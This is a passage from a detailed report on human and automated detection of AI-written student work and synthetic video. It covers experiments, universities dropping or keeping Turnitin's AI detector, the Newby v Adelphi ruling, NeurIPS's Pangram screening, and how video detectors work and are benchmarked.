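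Results differ on whether clips from commercial or open-source generators are harder to spot. In *DF26*, viewers recognised 65% of clips from commercial generators and 41% from open-source ones. In the experiment on crisis videos, they recognised 53% from commercial generators and 69% from open-source ones.

Altered footage of a real person can be just as difficult. Shykula and colleagues also showed their volunteers clips from two collections of mostly altered faces. The volunteers recognised 20 of 46 clips made with InSwapper, a face-swapping program, and 45% of those made with LatentSync, which reshapes lips to match new speech. But the volunteers heard no sound, so they could not check whether the lips matched the speech. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 viewers judged 75% of clips correctly overall, but had more trouble with subtle changes to part of a video than with an obvious change of visual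 style.

### Training, confidence and pooled votes on video

Training and other kinds of help improve accuracy somewhat. In the experiments that Diel and colleagues combined, average accuracy rose to 65% when participants had help such as feedback, AI support or versions that exaggerated the fakes' flaws. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found 62% accuracy across experiments designed to improve the detection of fake faces.

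Even direct feedback has had limited effects. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 videos from each of two older collections, were told the right answer after every video, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one collection and from 60% to 68% on the other. Some of this gain may be memory, since participants had already heard the answers, and it is weak evidence of how they would do on new videos. They also changed their minds about roughly three videos in ten, sometimes from a right answer to a wrong one.

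The training helped people catch more fakes without changing the false positive rate. Other training has made people too suspicious. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), an experiment with still images of faces, training improved the detection of fakes in nine of ten conditions. But for some generators, general training also made participants worse at recognising real faces. Training that focused on a specific generator did not have this effect.

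Watching AI videos can also make people doubt real ones. *Seeing is not believing* found that people who first watched videos openly labelled as AI-generated had more doubts about human-made videos than a control group did, and were less confident in their judgments. A marker who has just watched several AI-generated presentations may be unfairly suspicious of the next student.

A viewer's confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both. In the test by Hashmi and colleagues, people's confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

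Xue and colleagues found that participants' average certainty, 64%, was close to their average accuracy. But the least accurate quarter were right 45% of the time and 62% certain, while the most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time and only 67% certain. This probably exaggerates how badly people know their own ability. Each person judged only 18 videos, and luck alone would produce roughly two-thirds of the variance in scores, so the bottom quarter included many people who were just unlucky. Still, asking participants how sure they were would not have identified the good judges.

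Pooling votes worked well for text but can make video detection worse. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos from two collections. Individual viewers missed 55% of the manipulated videos in one collection and 37% in the other, while the majority verdict missed 72% and 44%. However, the majority wrongly flagged only 8% of real videos, compared with 23% for individuals.

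A majority vote amplifies whatever most people tend to do. Five independent readers who each recognise 90% of AI articles will recognise 99% by majority vote, but five independent viewers who each recognise 45% of fake videos will recognise only 41%. Even when viewers do better than that on average, some fake videos fool nearly everyone, and more votes don't help with those.

### The signs people look for and how long they last

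The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", for lists of exactly three things, and for vague, optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers often mistook any unusual word for a sign of AI and expected AI writing to contain more grammatical errors than human writing, when it actually contained fewer.

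Even valid signs of AI text can mislead experienced readers. When they wrongly flagged a human article, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve". A student who picks up such words from reading AI text would run the same risk of being wrongly flagged.

Some signs of AI-generated text stop working after a single model release. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. Reader 3 treated slang and contractions as evidence of a human author, and when o1-pro began using them, this reader's detection rate fell from 93% to 17%. The other four readers coped with the new model because they also relied on other signs, and their explanations shifted towards what made an article sound human. A lecturer who learned a short list of telltale words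 in 2023 may now miss AI-generated text for the same reason Reader 3 did.

Viewers of video find it harder to say what gave a fake away. According to *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, people seem to judge a face as a whole rather than search it for small flaws, since they do worse when the face is upside down or partly hidden. Soprano and colleagues asked viewers who had flagged a video whether the sound, the picture or both had been altered. For videos in one collection where only the sound was fake, viewers blamed the picture alone in 72% of flags and the sound alone in 1%. Viewers can evidently sense that something is wrong without knowing what it is. A misconduct panel should therefore be wary of a marker's explanation for a suspicion, even if the suspicion proves correct.

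These visual signs also go out of date. The volunteers in *DF26* recognised 75% and 70% of the fakes from the two collections of mostly altered faces, but only 53% of the fully generated clips. They were about equally good at recognising real clips from all three sources, so they had not simply become more inclined to call clips real. The signs that gave away altered faces were evidently less useful against fully generated scenes.

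The decline isn't steady, though, because newer generators aren't always more convincing to people. Viewers recognised 75% of clips from Wan 2.6, which was released in December 2025. They recognised only 52% of the clips that Wan 2.2, released five months earlier, made from written descriptions.

Experienced judges may keep their advantage longer with text than with video. Much of what the readers noticed was style, which a chatbot repeats across answers and its makers may see no reason to change. Viewers more often rely on flaws in movement or appearance, which developers are trying to remove. But nobody has yet run a close equivalent of Russell and colleagues' experiment on current video, and Sarfraz and colleagues recruited only people without professional experience in AI, computer graphics or video production. Practice may help with video too. Participants with more experience of generative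 AI misjudged fewer fake videos in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), and heavier users were more accurate in the survey by Xue and colleagues, although they also overrated themselves more.

### A marker who knows the student

In nearly all these experiments, people judged the work of strangers. The markers at Reading might have known some of the real students, but the work they marked was anonymous. A tutor who has read a student's drafts or heard the student speak in seminars can compare a submission with those. Even if the prose doesn't sound like AI, the tutor might notice that the essay ignores an objection the student raised the week before.

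Knowing a student's writing probably helps a marker detect AI-generated text, but it could also lead to false accusations. Students improve, get help from friends, and write differently for different modules. A tutor who expects weak work from someone may treat a good essay as suspicious, and anonymous marking exists partly to prevent that kind of prejudice. Three of the modules at Reading had more than 250 scripts each, so few markers could have known every student's writing.

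There is some direct evidence that viewers' familiarity with the person shown affects their detection of synthetic video. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found that familiarity was one influence on detection. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) describes an experiment with the same finding, but also one in which students rated videos of teachers and did not notice that some were deepfakes.

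Knowing a student probably helps a tutor detect some types of fake more than others. A tutor would easily notice a stranger presenting under the student's name. If software has put the student's face on that stranger, the face will match, but the voice, gestures or way of explaining things may not. A video generated from the student's photograph and a recording of their voice leaves fewer differences to notice.

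Tutors would also have more evidence than the viewers in most of these experiments, who watched short clips without sound. A ten-minute presentation gives a tutor time to notice a change in voice or an odd movement, and the tutor can compare it with an earlier recording of the same student. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 people reliably identified the synthetic clip after watching a real clip and a synthetic one in turn. However, they had the advantage over a tutor of knowing that one of the two was fake.

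## What happened when institutions relied on text detectors

Many universities acquired a text detector in April 2023, when Turnitin added one to the plagiarism software they already used. Since then, several have switched it off and published their reasons, and a New York court has annulled a misconduct finding that began with a detector score. Cases like these show how staff treat a score, which controlled tests can't show. They show much less about how often the scores were right, because usually nobody established who had written the flagged work.

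### Turnitin's defence of its detector

Turnitin has said from the start that its software supplies data and that instructors decide whether misconduct occurred. In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, put the false positive rate below 1%. Because the rate was not zero, she told instructors to use their own judgment and knowledge of the student, and to assume integrity if the evidence was unclear.

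According to the University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*, Turnitin said it would rather miss some questionable text than accuse someone falsely. Its test results from August 2023 fit that preference. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* reports that, when documents scoring above 20% were counted as AI-written, the detector caught 84.2% of AI-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers submitted before 2019.

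That sample of human writing is far larger than any in the independent tests, and Turnitin's archive holds a lot of student writing, which those tests mostly lack. But Turnitin was testing its own product, and the version it tested is now three years old.

A rate of 0.7% also produces many wrong flags when a company scans millions of papers. Higher Ed Dive reported that the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions by 14 May 2023 and scored 9.6% of them above 20%. If the 0.7% rate held for these submissions, at most about 7% of the flags were wrong, which is a respectable record but still means up to 270,000 papers in about six weeks.

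Turnitin's defence depends on instructors treating a flag as a reason to look further. Some of them treated it as the whole case.

### Washington State University

Washington State University (WSU) cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the plagiarism checker. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, WSU's vice provost, Bill Davis (2026), told instructors that the university had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in the autumn term of 2024. He wrote that even with a false positive rate of 1%, Turnitin had probably flagged "almost 1,485" of them wrongly.

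The figure of 1,485 is 1% of all the scans, not a count of actual errors, and it assumes that no student had used AI. If AI had written a fifth of the assessments, the same rate would give about 1,190 wrong flags. The true number could also be higher, since Davis gives Turnitin's claimed rate as 1–2% and mentions studies that found higher rates. These are flagged assessments, and a flag becomes an accusation only if an instructor acts on it.

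Davis also reports that 33% of hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector result without any other supporting evidence. The board decided only that the evidence was insufficient, and some of those students may well have used AI, so this isn't a false positive rate either. Davis doesn't say how many cases there were.

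The 33% shows that warning instructors is not enough. Turnitin tells them not to rely on the score alone, and WSU already had a policy against doing so. Instructors still brought cases based on the score alone, and students had to go through hearings that the evidence could not justify.

Davis also objected that instructors could see the detector's report but students could not, so a student had no chance to raise a problem first. Turnitin now lets instructors share the report, which partly addresses the objection. However, if students can see a score before the deadline, dishonest students can keep revising until it falls.

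The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* includes a post from faculty members who objected to the cancellation, and a reply. They had received no warning, and the change came in the middle of a term. Some had treated a flag as a reason to compare the submission with the student's earlier writing or to look for firmer evidence. The university's rules already prohibited relying on a flag alone, so the faculty members thought Davis was largely arguing against a misuse of the tool. They also asked how he had measured the "distress and anger" he reported among students.

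Their more practical complaint was that the university had not replaced the detector. WSU was expanding its subscriptions to AI products and encouraging people to use them, while offering instructors little help in spotting unauthorised use. Some courses could move to supervised assessment, but online and writing-heavy ones could not easily do so. In its reply, the Senate explained that the detector subscription was up for renewal and accepted that faculty should have had more notice. It mentioned only continuing discussions about replacement tools.

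The faculty's objection was reasonable, because an instructor without a detector will still suspect some students and will have to rely on personal impressions. Such impressions were very unreliable among the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment. Davis addressed this by ruling that suspicion is not sufficient for a finding either. That protects students, but it makes the instructors' lack of support more obvious.

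### Other universities that switched detection off

The University of Waterloo in Canada disabled Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on the unreliability of detectors and their bias against students whose first language is not English. In the university's own tests, the software labelled human writing as 100% AI-generated more than once. Waterloo also mentions the price, which it pays in US dollars, and concludes that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

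Waterloo's own tests are the most relevant here, because a lecturer would find a score of 100% hard to doubt. But the university doesn't say how many texts it tested, so its finding doesn't give an error rate. It also states that no product on the market can identify AI text effectively. Two of the three works it cites as evidence that detectors are unreliable date from 2023, and later tests of the best commercial detectors on plain AI text don't support a claim that broad. The claim is easier to defend for humanized or heavily mixed writing.

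Curtin University in Australia disabled Turnitin's AI-detection feature on all its campuses from 1 January 2026. The university's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) cites trust, clarity and better assessment as reasons and gives no error rate. Its *GenAI use at Curtin* also bars staff from using any AI detection tool to assess student work. A guide for Curtin staff adds that they cannot reliably detect or prohibit AI use when students work unsupervised. On that view, a more accurate detector would make little difference, because the university has stopped relying on unsupervised work to show who did what.

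Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025, after recording nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in a year, about 90% of them involving AI. Those figures come from internal documents, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). One nursing student was under investigation for six months, and her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs.

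The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the totals "substantially overstated". She said that ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including, immediately, any that rested on Turnitin's detector alone, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI (RNZ, 2025). These figures are hard to reconcile with the internal ones. If only a tenth of referrals concerned something other than AI, they could hardly account for half of the confirmed breaches unless most of the AI referrals had failed, which doesn't fit with a dismissal rate of about a quarter. So Broadley may be right about the totals, and ACU's figures are not a reliable basis for estimating Turnitin's error rate.

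Some universities leave Turnitin for reasons other than accuracy. The University of Southampton declined to renew its contract in a dispute over whether the company uses students' work to train AI, which Turnitin denies, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports that similar worries have led University College London to reconsider its use of the software. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) attributes the end of its detection contract to changed terms. A list of universities that have dropped Turnitin is therefore poor evidence of what they think of its detector.

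### Universities that kept it

The University of Melbourne still gives its staff access to Turnitin's detector, but they must find evidence beyond a high score before they can make an allegation. This could be invented references, odd file metadata or a marked difference from the student's earlier work. Melbourne also warns staff that false positives are more likely when the assignment or the student's writing is formulaic. Its evidence rule applies earlier in the process than WSU's, where a third of the AI cases reached a hearing despite violating the rule.

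It is difficult to tell how well the University of Melbourne's approach works because the university gives only Turnitin's own test results. It does not give the number of flags staff looked into or the number they confirmed from evidence other than the score.

Turnitin has published figures for Australian universities as a group. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) also reports that 10% of the submissions contained more than 80% AI-written text, compared with 3.5% worldwide in spring 2023. The comparison is rough because the countries and software versions differ, but the increase is consistent with surveys in which more students admit to using AI each year. The figures can't be used to check the detector's accuracy, since the detector produced them. UTS also points out that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed and the course allowed.

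### *Newby v Adelphi University*

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a course on world civilization. A tutor from the university's support programme for autistic students had helped him with it. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it a zero.

According to the ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Newby and the professor met on 20 November and gave different accounts of the meeting. In his petition, Newby says he denied using Grammarly, a writing assistant, to write the essay. In his report, the professor says Newby denied using AI but admitted using Grammarly. The professor reported him that day and recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity. Newby objected in writing and supplied results from two other detectors his parents had run, which gave the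 essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days, or the university would block his registration. The professor emailed Newby the next day to say he had assumed that the officer's team would examine the file and reach its own decision, but the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed on 5 December. The same officer rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence and reasoning good enough.

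Newby sued in July 2025. On 28 January 2026 Marber annulled both the violation and the rejection of his appeal, cancelled the sanction, and ordered Adelphi to remove the matter from Newby's record. She sits in the Supreme Court in Nassau County, which despite its name is a state trial court, so *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) is wrong to attribute the decision to a federal judge. The sanction was an order to attend a workshop, not expulsion, but Newby's mother told Newsday that the family sued because a second accusation could have led to expulsion. They spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

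A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Marber found that Adelphi had done both. The professor's email had undermined his own accusation, which left the decisions based on it "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi's code of conduct promised Newby an adviser of his choice, but the university had not let him consult one. The officer had not considered the results from the two other detectors. The right of appeal also meant little because the person who issued the original decision heard the appeal.

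Her reading of the email is debatable. The professor never withdrew his opinion of the essay, and mainly expressed surprise that nobody else had formed one. The real problem is that he expected the office to weigh the evidence, while the office relied on him. It is therefore unclear whether anyone had asked how reliable a Turnitin score of 100% was as evidence before the university declared Newby responsible.

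Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. She also did not find the parents' two detectors more accurate than Turnitin's. Their results were weak evidence, since a detector that misses a lot of AI text will clear most essays, but the officer still had to consider them. A university might have won with the same score if it had allowed an adviser, answered the student's evidence and arranged an independent appeal. In *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), the law firm LCW also focuses on procedure and concludes that, at private schools, someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

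### A writing rule at a research conference

NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference with a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 the track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The organisers then checked about 970 submissions with the detector Pangram 3.3.2. Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window to which it assigns a probability above 0.75 (NeurIPS, 2026). The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote every word.

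The detector gave 42.7% of the NeurIPS submissions a score of at least 90%. The organisers doubted this figure, so they ran the same software on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a pre-ChatGPT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. All of them scored below 50%. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of scores of 50% or more on human-written papers could still be as high as 2%, but that would account for only about 19 of the NeurIPS submissions.

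The organisers also worried that a few AI sentences might be enough to flag a 300-word window. When they repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Pangram misses more AI text in short passages, which explains part of the drop. Ten position papers written by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the long windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the short ones. A loss of three in ten would have reduced the share only to about 30%. The remaining drop suggests that many authors had mixed their own sentences with AI ones, although ten papers are too few to separate the two causes reliably.

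The organisers based their decisions on the short windows:

| Pangram score | Other grounds | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers in the track, or another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

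The organisers rejected 178 papers, normally without appeal, 77 of them on the score alone. Few universities would allow that. The results for the FAccT papers also come from the long windows, so they don't directly measure the error rate of the organisers' method. Still, a few random errors on short windows would be unlikely to push a human paper to 80%, because the software would have to flag four out of every five windows.

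The 22 rejections in the third row are harder to defend, because authors who denied using AI faced a lower threshold than those who admitted to some use. That makes sense if the score is right and the denial is false, but otherwise the rule penalises authors for telling the truth.

The organisers also tested whether Pangram would flag the editing that their rule allowed. They had GPT-5.5 edit a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits and none of the passages in which AI had completed the last 20% or less. By contrast, Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64.4% of AI-rewritten abstracts.

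Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, because at that rate the chance of no flags among ten edited passages would be about 1 in 30,000. The main reason is probably the editing instructions. NeurIPS asked for corrections and rewording that kept the author's claims, whereas Karr and colleagues gave the model more freedom to rewrite. NeurIPS also used shorter passages and a higher threshold, which both make flags less likely. But no flags in ten is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 26%, so the test is only mildly reassuring for an author who followed the rule.

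### Drafts, version histories and interviews

A detector score is more persuasive when evidence that doesn't depend on the wording supports it. For the 123 borderline papers, NeurIPS asked authors for an online document with its version history. They had to identify the version from before they used AI and the one just after the heaviest AI editing, then show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. This evidence addresses the rule's purpose far more directly than a score does, but it is a lot to ask of someone who didn't know in advance that they would need it.

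Online word processors such as Google Docs automatically save earlier versions, so a lecturer can see whether an essay was written over several evenings or appeared all at once. In *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, the ethics lecturer Collins (2026) describes having her students submit essays through Google Docs for this reason. The first ten she opened consisted largely of pasted paragraphs. She gave everyone whose work looked pasted 48 hours to explain, and six replied. One student said they disliked AI but had too much work and found AI too easy to use.

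Pasting alone doesn't prove misconduct, because some people write in one program and submit in another. A student can also retype an AI-written essay by hand, so a document history that shows gradual typing doesn't prove innocence. But retyped text tends to be entered in order, with few of the false starts and rearranged paragraphs found in most people's document histories. A university that wants to use these records should tell students beforehand to keep them. Curtin recommends Authorship, a Grammarly feature that records which parts of a document the student typed and which they pasted.

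Students can also fabricate drafts after they are accused. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, Kumar (2026) describes a student who answered his accusation by sending a ChatGPT conversation that began with a "first draft" closely matching the submitted essay. Pangram scored the draft as 100% AI, but the conversation's time stamp was more useful evidence because it showed that the student had started the conversation after the accusation, which no analysis of the wording could have established.

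How far drafts should change a panel's mind depends on how easily a student who cheated could fake them. Suppose 90% of honest students can show convincing drafts, and 30% of those who cheated can fake them. Suppose also that 89 students are flagged, of whom 80 cheated and 9 did not. About 57 of them will have no convincing drafts, and all but one of these will have cheated, so in this example missing drafts strengthen the case considerably. Good drafts still leave plenty of room for doubt, because 24 of the 32 students who have them will have cheated. If only 5% of those who cheated could fake drafts, about 12 students would have good drafts and just 4 of them would have cheated, so good drafts would usually clear the student.

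Some panels have asked for such evidence and then not weighed it properly. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* summarises one complaint from England and Wales. An autistic student submitted planning notes and pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university later accepted as the student's own. The panel still found misconduct. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the panel had compared the essay with other work without showing the student all of that work. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

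References are easier to check than style because a source either exists or doesn't. In one case, Turnitin flagged a postgraduate's essay that also cited non-existent sources, which the university treated as a strong sign of AI use. The student blamed poor record-keeping and provided the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found this unpersuasive, and the university offered to look at the case again. Invented references do suggest AI use, but dated drafts containing the same mistakes would be good evidence against it.

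An interview, like an oral examination, can test whether students understand what they submitted, but a student who can't explain the work may have forgotten it. In another complaint, a university relied entirely on a poor interview held long after the student had submitted the work. The OIA upheld the complaint because the interviewers had not shared their evidence beforehand or let the student explain how they had done the assignment. Universities can make mistakes even when they have a full transcript. In the complaint that also involved an outside tutor, the university said that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA found from the transcript that the student had mentioned only looking up synonyms on Google.

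These summaries cover only cases in which students complained, so they can't show how often panels make mistakes. The OIA says it receives few complaints about AI, and suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light.

### The burden of proof

Like the OIA, the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* places the burden of proof on the university. In practice, a flag can shift much of the work to the student. The student has to search for drafts, file histories and old notes, while the university needs only a report that took minutes to generate.

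Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, accepts some shift of this kind. Its guide by Awdry (2026), *Role-specific guide to promoting academic integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct*, says that staff should not use detection software alone as evidence against a student. But they can make a finding of misconduct if they have reasonable, evidence-based cause to think the student did not do the work, and the student can't answer questions about its content and how they produced it. Awdry also says that staff should not treat a missed meeting as an admission of guilt, and that a more serious penalty needs stronger evidence.

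The guide leaves open whether a detector score can count as the reasonable cause. If it can, a student who is falsely flagged and then interviews badly because of nerves could be found responsible without any independent evidence of AI use. A safer reading would require other evidence before the interview, such as a reference that doesn't exist or a file history showing that the whole essay was pasted in at once.

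NeurIPS openly put the burden on authors, arguing that reviewers should not have to work out whether AI was used responsibly. A conference can justify this more easily than a university. It has no obligation to publish anyone, and a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere, but a misconduct finding stays on a student's record.

Individual lecturers can shift the burden onto students without any formal decision. In a later term, Collins paid for Pangram and emailed every student whose essay scored 60% or more, telling them they could rewrite the essay or accept a C. Several insisted that they had written every word, and Collins found that she trusted both the software and her students. An honest student who received that email would have had to do the assignment twice or take a lower grade, even though no one had found that they broke a rule.

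## Tests of automatic detectors on synthetic video

A detector has far more to measure in a video than in an essay. A 500-word essay contains several hundred tokens, whereas ten seconds of ordinary video contain about 240 frames, each with around a million pixels or more. A detector trained on clips from the same generator can separate real from synthetic video almost perfectly using little more than a second of footage. However, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 240 frames hold much less than 240 times the evidence in one. Much of the evidence also lies in fine detail. Uploading a video usually changes almost every pixel and can destroy that detail, whereas copying an essay into a new file keeps every word.

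### What a video detector can measure

A face swap blends a new face into each frame. That face may differ slightly from its surroundings in sharpness, colour or camera noise, which leaves a narrow band of unusual pixels around its edge. A detector can learn to find that band without identifying the person.

Detectors can also check whether the soundtrack matches the speaker's lips. People close their lips to say "p", "b" or "m", so a detector can estimate the sounds and the mouth shapes separately and measure how well they match. A poor connection can also put the sound and picture of a genuine recording out of step, but usually by a steady delay that the software can correct. Programs that alter lip movements are designed to produce this match, so a good match doesn't prove that a video is genuine.

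Many generators first compute a small, compressed version of a picture, and a component called a decoder then enlarges it to full size. Enlargement can leave faint regular patterns or too little fine texture. A mathematical tool called the Fourier transform makes this measurable by splitting a picture into low frequencies, which are smooth areas, and high frequencies, which are edges and fine detail. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGC video detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features*, describe a detector that calculates four numbers from each frame's frequencies. One of them is:

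high-frequency share = strength of the high frequencies ÷ strength of all frequencies

Suppose the share is 0.12 in a camera recording and 0.07 in a generated version of the same scene. The lower share would suggest missing detail, but a blurred lens or heavy compression could also lower it.

Detectors can also examine movement by estimating how far and in which direction each small area of the picture moves between frames, a measurement called optical flow. When a real arm moves, neighbouring areas move together and their speed changes gradually. In generated video, the flow can break up at the edges of objects or change abruptly. Hong and colleagues show a clip in which a hand suddenly appears on someone's shoulder.

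### From many frames to one score

Hong and colleagues' detector processes appearance and motion separately before combining them. An image-recognition network turns each frame into 2,048 numbers, to which the detector adds the frequency measurements. Another network does the same for the optical flow. Two more networks then process each series forwards and backwards in time, so the description of each moment reflects what comes before and after it. The detector then uses the appearance of the scene to weight each motion measurement, and a final layer turns the result into one score.

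A simplified example with two measurements shows how that final layer works. Suppose that training has produced these weights:

z = 2 × frequency anomaly + 3 × motion anomaly − 2

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A clip with a frequency anomaly of 0.4 and a motion anomaly of 0.9 has a z of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. If the motion anomaly is 0.1 instead, z is −0.9 and the score is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the first clip. Training sets the weights to the values that best separate the real and synthetic examples, even if the measurements are unrelated to how the videos were made.

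Combining several kinds of evidence improved accuracy only slightly. The detector labelled 93.3% of the validation clips correctly using appearance alone, and 94.3% with frequency and motion added. The published precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of real clips using appearance alone, about 11% with frequency added, and about 7% with motion added instead. With all three, the rate was about 9%, so a university might prefer the version with only appearance and motion, even though its overall accuracy was a third of a point lower than the full system's.

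*EA-Swin* (Mai, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from a large video model already trained to represent ordinary footage, instead of hand-picked ones. The video model converts 32 frames into 16 time steps, each a grid of patches described by lists of numbers. EA-Swin compares each patch with the same position at nearby moments, then with its neighbours at the same moment, and combines the results using learned weights. A plain average would dilute the evidence if only one second in ten were suspicious, and performance fell when the researchers replaced the learned weights with an average.

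### Why face-swap benchmarks became inadequate

Early research concentrated on altered faces. FaceForensics++, a collection from 2019, paired 1,000 real videos with versions in which software had changed the face. In Facebook's 2020 competition, entries exceeded 80% accuracy on the public test set, but the winning entry labelled only about 65% of a hidden set of clips correctly. Detectors therefore struggled with unfamiliar fakes well before current video generators existed.

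In a fully generated video, the same model produces the face, the hair and the wall behind them, so there is no pasted face with a blending edge to find. Researchers responded with new benchmarks, but some leave out the older kind of fake. For example, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, exclude deepfake faces from their benchmark, AIGVDBench. A student could submit either kind, and a good result on one is little evidence of how well a detector would do on the other. The 2026 tests below also use only the images, so they don't show how well software can catch a mismatch between lips and sound.

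### Generators the detector has not trained on

AIGVDBench contains more than 440,000 videos and covers 31 generators. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on clips from just one of them, Open-Sora 2.0, and tested them on all the others. Of the 22 detectors that produced scores, 21 had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher on new clips from Open-Sora 2.0 itself. Results elsewhere varied enormously, as these six examples show:

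| Detector | Originally designed for | Average AUROC, 20 open-source generators | Average AUROC, 11 mostly commercial generators | AUROC, Jimeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens (better version) | Generated images | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Effort | Generated images | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| UniFormerV2 | Classifying ordinary video | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| X3D | Classifying ordinary video | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
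| DeCoF | Generated video | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| NPR | Generated images | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

NPR's 0.18 on Jimeng, a commercial generator from ByteDance, is much worse than guessing, because it means NPR gave the real clip the higher score in 82% of pairs. NPR's scores evidently reflected a difference between real and generated clips, but that difference ran the opposite way in its training data. A university could not correct for this without knowing which generator the student had used.

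The other 11 systems were general AI models that can answer questions about pictures or video. Most did little better than chance. DeepSeek-VL2 did best on videos from the commercial generators, with 75% accuracy, but was only 52% accurate on videos from the open-source ones.

Training a detector on a single generator is a harsh test, and a vendor would normally use many. Mai and colleagues collected about 127,000 videos, roughly half of them real, and trained a detector called EA-Swin on clips from ten generators, including Veo 3 and Sora 2. EA-Swin was 98.7% accurate on new clips from those ten and 97.4% accurate on clips from other sources. An older method, D3, was about 51% accurate on both because it flagged nearly every video as synthetic.

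The label "unseen" is slightly too strong for some of the sources EA-Swin was tested on. EA-Swin had not trained on Pika 2 or an earlier version of Kling, but it had trained on the first Pika and Kling 2. Another group of clips came from undisclosed generators, and Mai and colleagues believe the pool included Veo 3 and Kling 2, both of which were in the training set. These overlaps can't explain the whole result, because EA-Swin was 92% accurate even on Mochi, its weakest source.

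Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, checked how much such family resemblances matter. They trained nine detectors on clips from ten generators and tested them on 29 other sets of clips. Their own detector, FORGE, did best, averaging 93.9% accuracy overall and 91.9% on the 18 sets with no identifiable relative in the training data.

Averages like these can hide serious failures. FORGE was more than 90% accurate on 24 of the 29 sets but only 75.2% accurate on Sora 2. About half of the clips in each set were real, so the published figures imply that FORGE caught only about 52% of the Sora 2 videos and wrongly flagged about 2% of the real ones. EA-Swin, which had been trained on Sora 2 videos, caught 98% of the Sora 2 videos in its test. The two tests used different videos, but EA-Swin's training on Sora 2 probably explains much of the gap.

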